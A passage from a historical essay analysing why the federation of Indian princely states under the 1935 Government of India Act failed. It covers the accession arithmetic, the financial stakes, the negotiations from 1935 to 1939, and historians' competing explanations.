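Blocking the federation on seats alone required 53 seats, and so at least 28 rulers. Hyderabad had 5 seats, Mysore, Kashmir, Gwalior and Baroda had 3 each, and thirteen more states had 2 each. These 18 states held only 43 seats together, so they would have needed the support of ten states with 1 seat each. The states outside these 18 had 61 seats, enough to block the federation although they had only 35 per cent of the people, but well over a hundred rulers shared those seats and would have had to act almost unanimously.

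The eight rulers who could together block federation on the population requirement by staying out were those of Hyderabad, Mysore, Travancore, Kashmir, Gwalior, Jaipur, Baroda and Jodhpur. Their states had 40,459,500 people. Without Jodhpur the other seven had 38,333,518, which was too few. In June 1931 a newspaper had reported that the rulers of these same eight states generally favoured federation, so the British had good reason to concentrate on them.

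The Chamber's leaders had much less weight under these rules. Bikaner, Alwar, Patiala and Nawanagar, whose rulers had drawn up the plan for the Chamber in 1918, had 6 upper-house seats between them and less than 5 per cent of the states' people. The seven large states that had stayed out of the Chamber in 1921 had 19 seats and 43 per cent. The other states could have met both tests without these seven, but not if Kashmir and Gwalior had also refused to join.

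No single ruler, including the Nizam of Hyderabad, could veto the federation. If Hyderabad refused, the other states would still have had 99 seats and 64.5 million people, although states with 61 per cent of those people would then have had to join. Ashton argues that the federation could have started without Hyderabad if all the other states with salutes of 17 guns or more had accepted. He names 23 of them: four with 21 guns, six with 19 and thirteen with 17.

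The figures in the schedule do not support this claim. The 23 states meet the population requirement, with 39,645,027 people, but they have only 44 upper-house seats, 8 short of the 52 required. Ashton used the 1932 formula, which required at least half of the states with their own upper-house seats. His 23 would have met that condition, since the Act gave 44 states their own seats. Parliament instead counted all 104 seats, including the 35 shared by groups of smaller states.

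Eight more rulers could have supplied the missing seats, so Ashton is still right that the federation could have started without Hyderabad, though it would have been more difficult than he suggests. The population of his 23 states exceeded the required half by only 154,071, and only Karauli was small enough to drop out without taking the total below half. Even if the eight additional states had been the most populous available, a refusal by either Mysore or Travancore would have stopped the federation.

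### What joining would cost

The states had very different amounts of money at stake. Some paid the British an annual tribute and hoped to stop paying it. Others collected customs duties that would normally go to a federal government. Davidson's committee on the states' finances examined both in its report of July 1932, and Ashton gives the main figures.

The states paid 74 lakhs of rupees (some £555,000) in tribute each year, of which Mysore paid about 24.5 lakhs. The British government did not want to give up the tributes until it could also let the provinces keep the proceeds of their income tax, and the committee calculated that full remission on this basis would take twenty years. The committee recommended immediate relief only for the part of a tribute that exceeded 5 per cent of a state's revenue. This would have saved Mysore about 7 lakhs a year, but its chief minister demanded full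 remission.

The states kept 182 lakhs (nearly £1.4 million) in customs duties, and five states accounted for two-thirds of this. The table compares their receipts with the population figures in the Act.

| State | Customs kept (lakh of rupees) | Population | Rupees per head | Upper-house seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nawanagar | 44 | 409,192 | 10.75 | 1 |
| Bhavnagar | 30 | 500,274 | 6.00 | 1 |
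| Kashmir | 23 | 3,646,243 | 0.63 | 3 |
| Travancore | 12 | 5,095,973 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Cochin | 12 | 1,205,016 | 1.00 | 2 |

Nawanagar had about 45 times as much customs revenue per head as Travancore. Both were reluctant to give it up, but Travancore could have replaced the money far more easily. The committee recognised that the states also valued these privileges as an outward sign of their sovereignty, which no payment could fully replace. A state that paid no tribute and had no customs revenue had nothing to gain or lose from the terms on either. Hyderabad's main conditions concerned British protection and control of its own affairs, so remitting tributes would not have met them.

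In 1934 a joint committee of Parliament recommended that the coastal states keep duty only on goods consumed within their own territory. Two years later the Government of India agreed to let them also keep the duty on goods that passed into British India, up to 5 lakhs a year for Nawanagar and 2 lakhs for each of the others. In return the states promised not to use improper inducements to draw shipping away from British Indian ports, and allowed the government to inspect their arrangements.

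The accession threshold made these claims more serious than the sums suggest. If Hyderabad and the five customs states had all stayed out, states with 74 per cent of the remaining population would have had to join. If Mysore had also stayed out over its tribute, the figure would have been 84 per cent.

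## The negotiations with the states, 1935 to 1939

Officials in Delhi and London argued until February 1936 about how to negotiate with the rulers, which delayed the start of negotiations. The British did not settle the terms of their offer until the summer of 1938. By the time the rulers received it, in January 1939, many of them faced organised agitation in their states.

### Early commitments or patience

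In September 1935 Arthur Lothian, an additional Political Secretary in Delhi (not the Lord Lothian who had chaired the franchise committee), proposed to get the rulers' commitment first. Political officers would give every ruler the same draft Instrument of Accession, ask him to federate on its terms, and invite him to name the limitations he wanted. The British would examine these and draw up an Instrument for him to sign. Sir Richard Carter of the India Office thought this "a trifle crude". His office wanted the Secretary of State and the Viceroy to decide first which limitations they could accept. They would then consult the princes' lawyers in London, send out a draft, and use the rulers' comments to write standard limitations for each class of state. Nobody would ask a ruler whether he intended to join until the final stage, when there seemed to be enough accessions to start the federation.

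Lothian replied that it made no sense to fix standard limitations before anyone knew what the states wanted. He also thought the princes would grow more critical with time. Even those who disliked federation then regarded it as inevitable, so he wanted to "strike while the iron is hot". In January 1936 the India Office offered a slightly shorter procedure. Rulers would have six months to name their limitations without committing themselves to join, and political officers would return later with formal Instruments. Lothian accepted this in February.

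The India Office was going slowly on purpose. Patrick, one of its officials, had told Lothian in September that with a little patience the princes might "swim into the net of their own accord". While the bill was before Parliament, the Diehards had accused the government of hurrying the princes, and Lord Zetland, Hoare's successor as Secretary of State, wanted to avoid the same accusation. He and his advisers expected the rulers to see that a state outside the federation would have no voice in all-India affairs, while the central government would pay more and more attention to its elected legislature.

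This reasoning had a gap. The states had never had a voice at the centre, so a ruler who stayed out would be worse off than before only if enough others joined to start the federation. Until then he lost little by waiting. Ashton points out a different weakness in Lothian's plan, which was that Lothian assumed princes would commit themselves before they knew the terms. Willingdon had reported in 1933 that none of them would.

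London's procedure also gave the princes' lawyers a large role. Copland (1997), in *On the edge of the abyss*, finds that the officials who drafted the standard Instrument knew lawyers could easily use its complexity to cause delay. Even so, the India Office arranged to consult the princes' lawyers before it sent a draft to India.

### The emissaries

Lord Linlithgow, who succeeded Willingdon in April 1936, had chaired the parliamentary committee on the reforms and wanted to inaugurate the federation during his own term. In June he found that the Political Department's timetable left six months between each stage of the negotiations. He cut the intervals to three months, except for the last stage, when the rulers would consider the final offer. He could not hurry the India Office so easily. It had intended to send the draft Instrument in the spring, but it depended on parliamentary draftsmen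 and on the princes' counsel, who were "up to their eyes in court work", and the draft did not arrive until August.

Linlithgow first thought of calling a conference of as many princes as possible to explain federation to them. He gave up the idea because he feared that "one or two voluble individuals" would alarm everyone else. He had some reason for this fear, since the princes' last large meeting on the subject, at Bombay in February 1935, had declared the bill unacceptable. He decided to approach the rulers separately, but not through the political officers who usually dealt with them, because he had the impression that most of these officers knew very little about federation. He told Zetland that he was sending the senior officers a copy of the Act, with a guide, to read during the monsoon.

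The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, chose three personal emissaries. Courtenay Latimer would tour Baroda, Gujarat and the Deccan, and Francis Wylie would tour Kashmir, Rajputana and the Punjab. Arthur Lothian would visit Hyderabad, Mysore, Travancore, Cochin and Central India.

Linlithgow wanted the emissaries to be able to tell a ruler on the spot the most the government would concede on certain financial questions. Zetland objected that the princes were "shy birds" who might take fright if they felt pushed, and he insisted that the first visits should only explore and explain. The emissaries therefore set out in October 1936 to gather facts. Linlithgow told them he hoped to see the federation working by 1 April 1938.

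Even this limited mission raised suspicion in the Commons. Hansard (1936) records that Sir Alfred Knox, a Conservative MP, asked the India Office to warn the emissaries against putting undue pressure on the princes. R.A. Butler, the junior minister, answered that the princes had said they were satisfied with the help they were getting.

These visits encouraged rulers to ask for a great deal. An emissary could not tell a ruler which limitations the government would refuse, and under the Act a ruler could not add a limitation after the federation had begun. It was therefore safer to ask for too many at this stage than too few. Each ruler also saw the emissary alone, so he did not have to reconcile his demands with those of other states.

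### What the rulers wanted

The tours lasted until January 1937. Wylie reported in November that none of the princes he had met showed any practical understanding of the Act, and that all of them feared a flood of federal officials they could not control. He still considered their limitations "not excessively serious or numerous" and a fair basis for negotiation.

Wylie wrote this before he reported on the two best-known rulers on his tour, Patiala and Bikaner. Patiala proposed 40 limitations. He walked out of the discussions more than once, leaving his legal adviser with Wylie, and when he did take part he spoke so bitterly that Wylie was convinced he hated the whole scheme. Bikaner proposed 116 limitations and greeted Wylie's remarks with "scorn and derision". The totals are a poor guide to how much each man wanted to keep, since one limitation on customs could matter more than a dozen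 on minor subjects. Bikaner had been the federation's chief advocate among the princes, but Wylie discounted his opposition because he thought that most other Rajputana rulers regarded him as "an out-of-date windbag".

In Mysore, Lothian found Sir Mirza Ismail more interested in money than in politics. Ismail still wanted the British to remit Mysore's tribute in full, and said that it could then federate without difficulty. Lothian's assistant from the finance department, Jeremy Raisman, suggested informally that the British might remit the tribute if Mysore gave up its postal privileges and its revenue from match and sugar duties. This went beyond the emissaries' instructions, and Zetland complained in March 1937 that other states would treat it as a sign that they could make similar bargains. The British eventually agreed, however, to remit Mysore's tribute in return for its privileges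 over post and salt.

Hyderabad presented the greatest difficulty. The Nizam wanted to keep:

- his own currency
- his own postal system
- substantial control over the state's railways
- the right to employ Arabs and Africans in his army and police

He also wanted Britain to guarantee his dynasty, using only troops from communities that were not politically hostile to his government. His advisers admitted that these conditions did not fit ordinary ideas of a federation. They explained that in other federations the desire for unity had outweighed the members' separate interests, but that "with the Indian States the urge to unity is not dominant".

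Opinion inside Hyderabad made it harder for the Nizam's ministers to compromise. The Mulkis, Hyderabadis who campaigned under the slogan "Hyderabad for the Hyderabadis", already resented British paramountcy and saw federation as a further loss of sovereignty. They particularly distrusted Sir Akbar Hydari, who came from outside the state and had supported federation in London, and Lothian doubted that he could "deliver the goods".

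The emissaries found that rulers everywhere had imagined a much looser union than the one in the Act. *The Story of the Integration of the Indian States* (Menon, 2024), a reissue of a 1956 history by an official who had worked on the reforms in Delhi, sets out the rulers' reasoning. They were not asking to join, and had to decide whether they would be safer inside the federation than outside it. Once in, they could not leave. The Federal Court would make the final ruling on what the constitution meant, so nobody could predict how the federation would use its powers. A ruler therefore owed it to his successors to protect as much as he could before he signed. Menon had little patience with the princes, which makes his summary of their argument more convincing, and the argument was also sound given the terms of the Act.

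### The match and sugar duties

In April 1937 Butler was still describing the collection of limitations as a preliminary to negotiation (Hansard (1937)). Linlithgow and Zetland had begun to differ over what to offer. Zetland talked with several rulers in England that May and concluded that most of them did not want to join. According to Menon, Zetland thought Linlithgow was dealing with "unwilling sellers" and would be tempted to bid too high. A concession that looked small when one state asked for it might do serious damage if every state received it. Zetland therefore wanted to fix the maximum concession on every subject before making a complete offer to the major states. Linlithgow was more hopeful. He believed most rulers were reluctantly accepting the inevitable, and he did not want negotiations to slacken.

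The negotiators argued mostly about the excise duties on matches and sugar, which the Government of India had introduced in 1934. The government needed the states to charge the same rates, because otherwise factories in the states could undersell those in British India. It paid all the proceeds of the match duty into a common pool and divided them according to population, so even a state without a match factory received a share. States that manufactured sugar kept the duty they collected on it. In a federation, however, the federal legislature would decide how to distribute the proceeds of such duties.

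The emissaries had suggested what they called the status quo principle, under which a state would accept federal authority over a tax but permanently keep the revenue it already received from that tax. In August 1937 Linlithgow asked Zetland to adopt this principle for match and sugar duties, salt, corporation tax and the customs of the coastal states, and to amend the Act if necessary. He admitted that an amendment would reopen the quarrel in Parliament and anger politicians in British India, who already thought the federation too favourable to the princes. But he argued that states would not join at an immediate loss of revenue unless they feared the consequences of staying out, and he saw no sign that they did. He also expected the princes to raise their demands if the British postponed the question.

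Zetland replied that Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Minister, would be very unwilling to bring in a bill that might divide the Conservatives again. He also thought it unfair to British India to give the states a permanent privilege. In November he proposed that the states lose their revenue from the duties on matches and sugar by stages over a fixed period. Linlithgow did not think the princes would accept this. Zetland gave way on both duties in June 1938, two months after the date by which Linlithgow had hoped to see the federation working.

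| Revenue | What the states already had | British decision, June 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Match duty | A share of the common pool | States could keep up to the amount they had received in 1936-37 |
| Sugar duty | The proceeds of duty collected in the state | States could keep up to the amount they had received in 1936-37 |
| Customs of the coastal states | Agreements of 1936 that let them keep some duty on goods passing into British India | Agreements to continue, but no guarantee in the terms of accession |
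| Salt | Special agreements with some states | No concession |
| Corporation tax | Mysore and Indore levied their own | No concession beyond the ten years that the Act allowed |

At Linlithgow's suggestion, the British put the concession into each Instrument as a limitation, so Parliament did not have to amend the Act. Zetland agreed to it on condition that the offer be final on every major issue.

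They also disagreed over publicity. Zetland wanted to publish the terms so that the public would blame the princes if they refused. Sir Hawthorne Lewis, the Reforms Commissioner in Delhi, thought publication might help persuade them, because public comment would show them how good the terms were. Linlithgow feared that hostile comment would give them an excuse to refuse before they had read the details, and he persuaded Zetland to wait. Menon says the Political Department also opposed publication. He accuses it of emphasising what rulers would lose by joining and then searching for ways to compensate them. Menon served under Lewis, so he was hardly neutral between the two departments, but Ashton's account of the correspondence also shows Delhi asking for more concessions and London resisting them.

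In January 1937 Linlithgow asked Zetland to let him "take a few risks" and press the rulers directly, without threatening them. Zetland advised caution because Churchill was looking for signs of pressure and Lancashire cotton merchants and shipping interests, fearing for their trade with India, increasingly opposed federation. With few other options, Linlithgow tried to make the terms more attractive to the rulers.

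### Agitation in the states

Congress won clear majorities in six of the eleven provinces in the 1937 elections. It formed ministries there in July and later in two more provinces. Its success encouraged people in the states to demand civil liberties and responsible government from their rulers.

The Congress leadership had tried to avoid this fight. In August 1935 its Working Committee had declared that the states' subjects must carry on their own struggle, with only moral support from Congress. The All-India States' People's Conference resented this, and so did Congress members who opposed the party's right wing. Some of these dissidents organised committees in Mysore, partly to strengthen their position inside Congress, and in October 1937 a civil disobedience campaign began there. The All-India Congress Committee passed a resolution supporting the campaign, which Gandhi criticised. In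 February 1938, at Haripura, the party reached a compromise that let Congress committees in the states continue but barred them from acting in the party's name without permission.

The compromise did not stop the agitation. Leaders of the States' People's Conference held that it did not forbid new committees, and encouraged their followers to form them. Campaigns spread to Hyderabad, Kashmir and Travancore, and to small states in the Deccan and Orissa that lay among Congress-governed provinces. In January 1939 Major Bazalgette, the political agent, was murdered during the disturbances in Ranpur, one of the Orissa states.

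Most British officials and the princes thought that Congress was trying to force elections on the states so that it could win their seats in the federal legislature. Ashton rejects this and regards the agitation as a by-product of the party's internal quarrels. He makes a good case for how it started, but the princes understood what Congress leaders wanted. Linlithgow's son Glendevon (1971) reports in *The Viceroy at Bay*, a study of his father, that Gandhi told the Viceroy in April 1938 that the states must accept the principle of electing their federal representatives. In December Gandhi wrote that there was no half-way house between the extinction of the states and full responsible government in them. He also advised the rulers to make friends with an organisation that might soon replace the paramount power.

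The India Office had expected this kind of danger to drive the princes into the federation, where their large share of the seats would let them restrain a Congress government at the centre. A ruler who stayed out would face Congress without that influence.

The princes drew a different lesson from events in the provinces. Organisers could plan a campaign in a province and send it across the border into a state, and Congress ministries declined to use their legal powers to stop them. The provincial governors could have used special powers to protect the states, but in five of the six provinces with Congress majorities they were reluctant to do so because they believed their ministries would resign. Under the Act, the Governor-General was to protect the states' treaty rights with similar reserve powers. The princes reasoned that he would be just as reluctant to use them if he risked losing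 the federal ministry.

Events in Rajkot, a small state in western India, did little to reassure the princes. In December 1938 its ruler, the Thakor Sahib, agreed with Vallabhbhai Patel, a Congress leader, to set up a committee on reforms. Patel was to recommend seven of its ten members, but the ruler then rejected some of his names. Gandhi began a fast on 3 March 1939 to make the ruler keep his word. The Viceroy, Linlithgow, intervened by offering to refer the dispute to the Chief Justice of India, who decided in Gandhi's favour. Gandhi later renounced his fast as misguided and apologised. Linlithgow had mediated between a prince and Congress at a time when the princes were relying on him for protection, although the Thakor Sahib may well have broken his promise, so the British had not simply deserted him.

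Some small states began to doubt that they could hold out alone. In the summer of 1938 the Chief of Sangli, whose state lay among British provinces, wrote that such states could not cope with the demands for change. He suggested that they share services such as education, health and justice. In January 1939 the ruler of Aundh, in the Deccan, gave his subjects a constitution that allowed an assembly to dismiss his ministers. Linlithgow was alarmed that the ruler had done this without advice from the Political Department, and feared that other rulers would hurry to make terms with Congress.

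That March, Linlithgow told the Chamber of Princes that Britain would stand by its treaties. He also urged the rulers to live in their states, limit their privy purses and introduce popular institutions. In private he told sixteen leading princes that "the old order has gone for ever".

### The offer and the Hydari Committee

The British had shown the terms to ministers from eight important states in September and October 1938. Only D.A. Surve, the prime minister of Kolhapur, said he was fully satisfied. Ismail accepted the arrangement for Mysore's tribute but wanted the British to carry it out before the federation began. Hydari warned that the Nizam would be shocked to find federal officers working inside Hyderabad. All the ministers except Surve objected that the terms did too little to safeguard treaty rights outside the federal field, such as Hyderabad's claim to military protection.

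Rulers and ministers meeting in Bombay that November repeated the demand for safeguards, but the British did not change the terms. At the end of January 1939 Linlithgow sent the revised draft Instrument to every ruler entitled to a gun salute. In his letter he offered no prospect of substantial changes and gave the rulers six months to say whether they would join on these terms.

The Chamber appointed a committee of ministers under Hydari to examine the draft. The committee met in April and found the draft unacceptable without better protection for the rights outside the federal field. The princes wanted each Instrument to include a full schedule of these rights, which would become part of the constitution. If the federal government infringed one, the state could go to the Federal Court, and the British would have to enforce the judgment.

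Hydari's position had changed since the Simla conference of 1932, where he had opposed binding tribunals for disputes between the states and the Crown. In 1939 the princes wanted a court for a different purpose, mainly to restrain the federal government, but they asked for it because they no longer trusted the Crown to use its discretion on their behalf.

A larger conference met in Bombay in June. By its own count, it was attended by more than fifty princes, about fifty representatives of absent rulers, and about a hundred other ministers and secretaries (Hansard 1939). On 12 June it resolved that the terms were "fundamentally unsatisfactory" for the reasons in Hydari's report, and "therefore, unacceptable". It added that the British government could not intend to close the door on an all-India federation. Ashton sometimes dates this decision to April, but the text and date in Hansard (1939)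 show that the conference took it in June. Another answer in Hansard (1939) places the Hydari Committee in April, which probably explains the confusion.

The resolution rejected these terms and invited the British to offer better ones. *A Check to Federation* (1939), published in The Spectator that week, noted that the vote was unanimous, but that the conference was not fully representative and some princes had already said they would join. The rulers still had to reply individually, but the conference had given any who disliked the terms a common position to support.

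Before the conference, Linlithgow had asked for permission to pressure the princes. The British government had promised Parliament not to do this, while Churchill and the other Diehards were free to urge the princes to refuse. Glendevon, drawing on what the Mysore representative told Zetland, attributes the princes' refusal mainly to fear of the Congress campaign. The demand for a schedule of rights partly supports this, since the campaign had exposed the weakness of the reserve powers. But since 1936, before the campaign began, the rulers had been trying to protect their sovereignty and revenue with long lists of limitations.

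### The last attempts and the suspension

British officials privately agreed with the princes that the guarantees were weak. In March 1939, Linlithgow assured the Chamber that Britain would keep its treaties. That same month, Sir Findlater Stewart, the senior official at the India Office, considered Hyderabad's request for military protection and concluded that Britain could promise only to meet its obligations "if it could". Stewart thought that saying this openly would be a "confession of weakness" and that the Nizam would regard it as an empty promise anyway, so he preferred to say nothing about treaty rights outside the federal field.

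On 17 July Zetland admitted to Linlithgow that London had the same doubts as the princes, "even if we do not say so in so many words". He acknowledged that the British were still telling the princes to rely on the Governor-General's special responsibility and on Britain's ability to honour its treaties. The letter is strong evidence that the rulers' main objection was reasonable, because Zetland was writing privately to the man who had to defend the offer, and he had no evident reason to exaggerate.

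Linlithgow made one more attempt that month. A minister from a prominent state had told the Political Department that Baroda, Kashmir and the coastal states of Kathiawar would probably join if the British guaranteed their customs rights. Linlithgow proposed to write these rights into their Instruments of Accession. He thought that Hyderabad and Mysore had more or less rejected federation, but that the example of Baroda and Kashmir would bring other states round to it.

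Zetland asked why the British should protect selected rights of a few states and refuse the same protection to the rest. He thought it almost impossible to redraft many old treaty rights in a form a court could apply, and he doubted that legal guarantees would eventually survive political opposition. He also asked whether the plan would bring in enough states, and Linlithgow could not assure him that it would. On the Act's population figures, a federation without Hyderabad and Mysore would have needed states with about 68 per cent of the remaining people, and two large accessions alone would still have left it well short of the population required. Zetland rejected the proposal on 22 July.

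On 4 August a minister told Sir Henry Croft, one of the Diehards, that the government still stood by its promise not to press the princes (Hansard (1939)). On 21 August Linlithgow met the Chamber's Standing Committee at Simla. He told its members that the decision was theirs, but that he thought the offer very favourable. If the princes held together, he said, no political party could safely ignore their share of the seats.

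Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September. Eight days later, according to the official report of the Council of State (1940), Linlithgow told the central legislature that the government had no choice but to "hold in suspense" its preparations for federation, which remained its objective. On 18 September he wrote to Zetland that they should "keep the threads in our hands" and be ready to resume after the war if federation under the Act was still practicable.

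## Competing explanations for the failure of the federation

When Linlithgow suspended the preparations in September 1939, the federation was nearly a year and a half behind his timetable and too few rulers had agreed to join. In the 1950s, two of the politicians who had planned the federation blamed its failure on delay, particularly by Delhi. Historians have since disagreed about who caused the delay and whether an earlier start would have made any difference.

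### Delay and the India Office

Samuel Hoare, by then Viscount Templewood, wrote in 1954 that the federation could have begun before the war if the Act had become law in 1933 instead of 1935. He blamed the Diehards for the two-year delay, but also thought that enough princes would have joined if Delhi had made "greater efforts" to explain the advantages. In 1957 the Earl of Halifax, formerly Lord Irwin, wrote that the authorities in India had been too much in awe of treaty rights to push the princes, whereas the India Office had been "working night and day" for the scheme. In a private letter to Hoare, he wrote more bluntly that Willingdon had liked the princes and disliked the British Indian leaders, and that Linlithgow "did not really get on in human terms with anybody".

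Ashton uses the official correspondence to shift most of the blame to London. The India Office chose the slower procedure in 1935, sent the draft Instrument of Accession months late and resisted the concession on match and sugar duties for ten months, while Linlithgow kept asking to go faster. In 1957 Arthur Lothian, whose quicker plan the India Office had rejected, raised the matter with Halifax, who admitted that he would not have exonerated London so completely if he had known of the correspondence.

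Ashton also suspects that Hoare originated the leisurely approach. Ashton's evidence is a note that Lothian wrote in 1962. According to Lothian, Zetland's draft memoirs had blamed Hoare, then Foreign Secretary, for vetoing Delhi's proposals, and the Cabinet Secretary persuaded Zetland to cut the passage. This is indirect testimony from a man defending his own record. Ashton calls Hoare's role likely in his chapter on the negotiations but treats it as a fact in his conclusion. The case against the India Office does not depend on Hoare's role, because the letters of 1935 and 1936 show the delay regardless of who first thought of it.

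Ashton argues that the delay mattered because the princes' ground for refusing in 1939 did not exist before the Congress agitation began in October 1937. The agitation had exposed how little protection they would have for treaty rights outside the federal field. Without it, he thinks, they would have been "hard pressed to find an alternative reason". He therefore suggests that most states except Hyderabad, including the other large ones, would have joined if the British had asked them in 1937 or earlier. In his conclusion he makes the weaker, more defensible claim that it is "not inconceivable" that enough of them would have done so.

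### Congress and the Muslim League

Moore (1974), in *The Crisis of Indian Unity, 1917-40*, rejected the argument about delay altogether. According to Ashton, Moore argued that the federal constitution could not work because it met the minimum demands of neither Congress nor the Muslim League, the main Muslim party. Congress objected chiefly to the Viceroy's reserve powers. The League feared that Hindus would dominate the central government and that Muslims would have too little protection against it. If Moore is right, the federation would have broken down even if it had started earlier.

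Ashton replies that a party could reject the constitution in principle and still work within it. He cites the historian B.R. Tomlinson, who described Congress's attitude as "rejection in theory and a readiness to come to terms in practice". Congress's conduct in the provinces supports this, since it formed ministries under an Act it had opposed. But Congress had more to gain in the provinces, because it could govern several of them alone, while the distribution of federal seats made a majority at the centre very unlikely.

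Ashton's argument about the League rests on timing. The historian Peter Hardy found that Muslim politicians fought the 1937 provincial elections assuming that India would remain united under a federation. They were also weak and divided at the time. In January 1939 Zetland warned Linlithgow that Muslim opposition might be even more embarrassing than Congress's, and on 5 November Muhammad Ali Jinnah, the League's leader, demanded an assurance that the British would reconsider the whole Act. Moore's description therefore fits the end of 1939 much better than it fits 1936, and Ashton takes this change as another reason to think that the lost years mattered. He does not claim to prove that the federation would have succeeded if the princes had joined.

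Moore's argument also applies mainly to the period after the federation would have started. Congress and the League might have wrecked it then, but they had no vote on whether it started and could prevent it only by influencing Parliament or the rulers. Congress did influence the rulers, who would have been permanently joining a government that a hostile party might paralyse or control.

### The rulers' reasons

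Harrison Akins, in *The All-India Federation, or the first failed accession*, attributes the failure to the princes' direct relationship with the Crown. Their sovereignty came from British recognition, so they resisted any outside constitutional change that might threaten that relationship. A federal government controlled by the parties of British India would have come between them and the British, and could have encroached on their autonomy.

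Akins's argument fits the Nizam and the Maharaja of Rewa well, since both wanted the Crown to remain free to protect them. It is less convincing for the Chamber's leaders, who offered to join a federation in 1930 partly to escape the Crown's own officials. The princes did not object to every outside authority, either. Those who met at Simla in 1932 accepted a Federal Court, and in 1939 the princes wanted to give it more to do. The Spectator described them in June 1939 as opposing "this particular instrument", not accession itself. Akins's argument is more convincing if it means that the princes would accept a new authority only where it left the Crown's obligations to them intact.

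In *From Raj to Republic*, a study of Hyderabad and the making of the Indian republic, Purushotham gives a more favourable account of what the Act offered the states. He argues that the British planned the federation to shore up the imperial order, and that by 1936 Hyderabad and other states seemed to have secured their sovereignty. He traces their bargaining power to the Indian States Committee's opinion that the British should not hand over the states without their agreement, which created what he calls "the princely veto".

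Purushotham argues that Congress turned against princely rule in the late 1930s because the rulers appeared to have done so well out of the 1935 Act. Ashton treats the agitation mainly as a by-product of quarrels inside Congress. The difference matters for the argument about delay, because if the Act provoked the campaign, a federation that began in 1937 would probably have faced it too, with the rulers already inside and unable to leave.

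Purushotham's earlier article, *Federating the Raj*, calls the princely states "a decisive factor" in the failure of federation and the turn to partition. This claim concerns the effects of the states' conduct and could be true whatever the rulers' motives were. The article argues that many people had seen a federation as the most plausible way to keep India united and settle the conflict between the Hindu majority and the Muslim minority. The order of events gives this some support. Jinnah made his demand two months after Linlithgow suspended the preparations, and in March 1940 the League called for independent states in the Muslim-majority regions. But Zetland had noticed the danger of Muslim opposition five months before the princes voted, so their refusal cannot have caused all of that opposition.

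Narendra Singh, from the ruling family of Sarila, gives a simpler explanation in *The maharajas' emasculation* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of Copland's book on the princes. He recalls that his father, who represented small states at the London conferences, said the rulers came home convinced that Congress could not shake the British, and so saw no need to disturb the status quo. Narendra Singh adds that political officers made little effort to persuade them. In Bundelkhand, the part of central India where Sarila lay, he remembered only one initiative by the British resident, a Christmas week of cricket, tennis and squash that was supposed to help the princes take a united view of federation.

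Narendra Singh was repeating a family recollection more than sixty years after the conferences. But in 1931 Hoare found the princes talking as if the British would be gone within five years. The rulers probably held different views, and some may have changed their minds as civil disobedience rose and fell.

He also believed that most rulers of middling and small states would have joined if the British had "cracked" the whip "even lightly". By the Act's figures, if every state had joined except the eight whose rulers could block the federation on population, it would still have been about 970,000 people short of the required population. The British would then have needed only one of the eight, but more if even a few of the middling states had held out. Light pressure might have brought the federation close to starting, though Narendra Singh gives no evidence that rulers such as those of Patiala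 and Bikaner would have yielded to it.

Copland does not think federation was doomed from the start, and describes officials as cautiously optimistic in 1935 and 1936. Ashton partly blames the princes for the delay, but Copland's point that their lawyers could use the Instrument of Accession to stall makes it harder to separate delay from reluctance. A ruler who wanted to avoid federation could do so for years by asking for clarification. A faster timetable would have forced him to decide, but would not have made him more willing to join.

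### An offer in 1936

The explanations differ on what would have happened if the British had made a final offer in 1936, before the agitation, and on what a schedule of treaty rights would have achieved.

| Main cause of failure | Final offer in 1936 | Hyderabad | Schedule of treaty rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (Ashton) | Enough rulers accept | Refuses at any date | Not needed in 1936, but might win acceptance in 1939 |
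| Opposition of Congress and the League (Moore) | The federation may begin but soon breaks down | Its decision matters little | Gives Congress another objection |
| Fear of losing the direct tie with the Crown (Akins) | Most rulers refuse or demand sweeping exemptions | Refuses | Helps only if the Crown remains bound to the states |
| Confidence in British strength (Narendra Singh) | Most rulers refuse unless the British press them | Refuses | Makes little difference |

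The best evidence of how the rulers would have received an early offer is what they told Linlithgow's emissaries in the winter of 1936-37. Wylie thought the limitations they wanted were a fair basis for negotiation, which supports Ashton, but Patiala and Bikaner were already resisting him before the agitation began.

A more serious weakness in Ashton's argument is that it combines the terms of 1938 with the political conditions of 1936. He says that the princes would have struggled to find another reason to refuse because the offer was so favourable in other respects. But he is referring to the offer they received in 1939, which included financial concessions that Zetland did not approve until June 1938. An offer in 1936 would not have included the guarantee of match and sugar revenue, because the British learned only from the emissaries' tours that they needed to offer it. Ashton's counterfactual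 would therefore have required the British to concede more as well as move faster.

The princes' concern for treaty rights was also older than the agitation, since in April 1932 the Chamber had made them a condition of joining. But the agitation gave the princes new evidence that the reserve powers were unreliable. In 1936 a ruler could still hope to be protected by those powers and by the Indian States (Protection) Act of 1934, which Purushotham describes as a guarantee against activities organised in British India. By late 1938 he had seen provincial governors hold back for fear of losing their ministries. More rulers would therefore probably have accepted the same terms in 1936 than in 1939, but it is doubtful that there would have been enough of them. Without Hyderabad, the refusal of either Mysore or Travancore would have stopped the group of states that Ashton had in mind.

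Hyderabad's refusal does little to decide between the explanations based on the rulers' motives, because all of them predict it. Ashton calls Hyderabad "a hopeless case" on the ground that the Nizam was already thinking of independence, which he believed would be viable if he could obtain the port of Masulipatam. But the government file Ashton cites for this dates from 1945. Purushotham reports that in the 1936 settlement over Berar, the Nizam gave up his claim to a corridor to the sea at Masulipatam. In return, the British recognised his sovereignty over Berar more openly. He could fly his flag on public buildings there, they would consult him about the governor, and his heir became Prince of Berar.

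The Nizam was evidently willing to bargain then. Willingdon even told him that he should now be prepared to join the federation for Berar, though this would not have committed Hyderabad itself. The conditions the Nizam gave the emissaries, which included a British guarantee of his dynasty, are better evidence that he would have refused. Ashton was probably right about Hyderabad, but because the Nizam demanded too much, not because he had already settled on independence.

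In July 1939 Linlithgow proposed guaranteeing the customs rights of a few states in their Instruments of Accession, which was the closest anyone came to testing the schedule. If the minister who prompted the proposal was right that these states would then join, several important rulers objected to the terms they were offered, not to federation on principle. The evidence is thin, because the minister had every reason to encourage a better offer and Zetland refused to try the idea. A schedule would also have made Moore's problem worse, because it would have let a court overrule federal ministers on behalf of rulers whom Congress already considered over-represented.

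The evidence suggests that the rulers' reluctance was the main cause and that delay made it harder to overcome. By 1936 most of them disliked the scheme, but many were still willing to negotiate. The agitation then hardened their demands just as the British government was deciding what to offer. Moore may well be right that the federation would have broken down later, but the plan failed before this could be tested.

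### Whether the rulers were wrong to refuse

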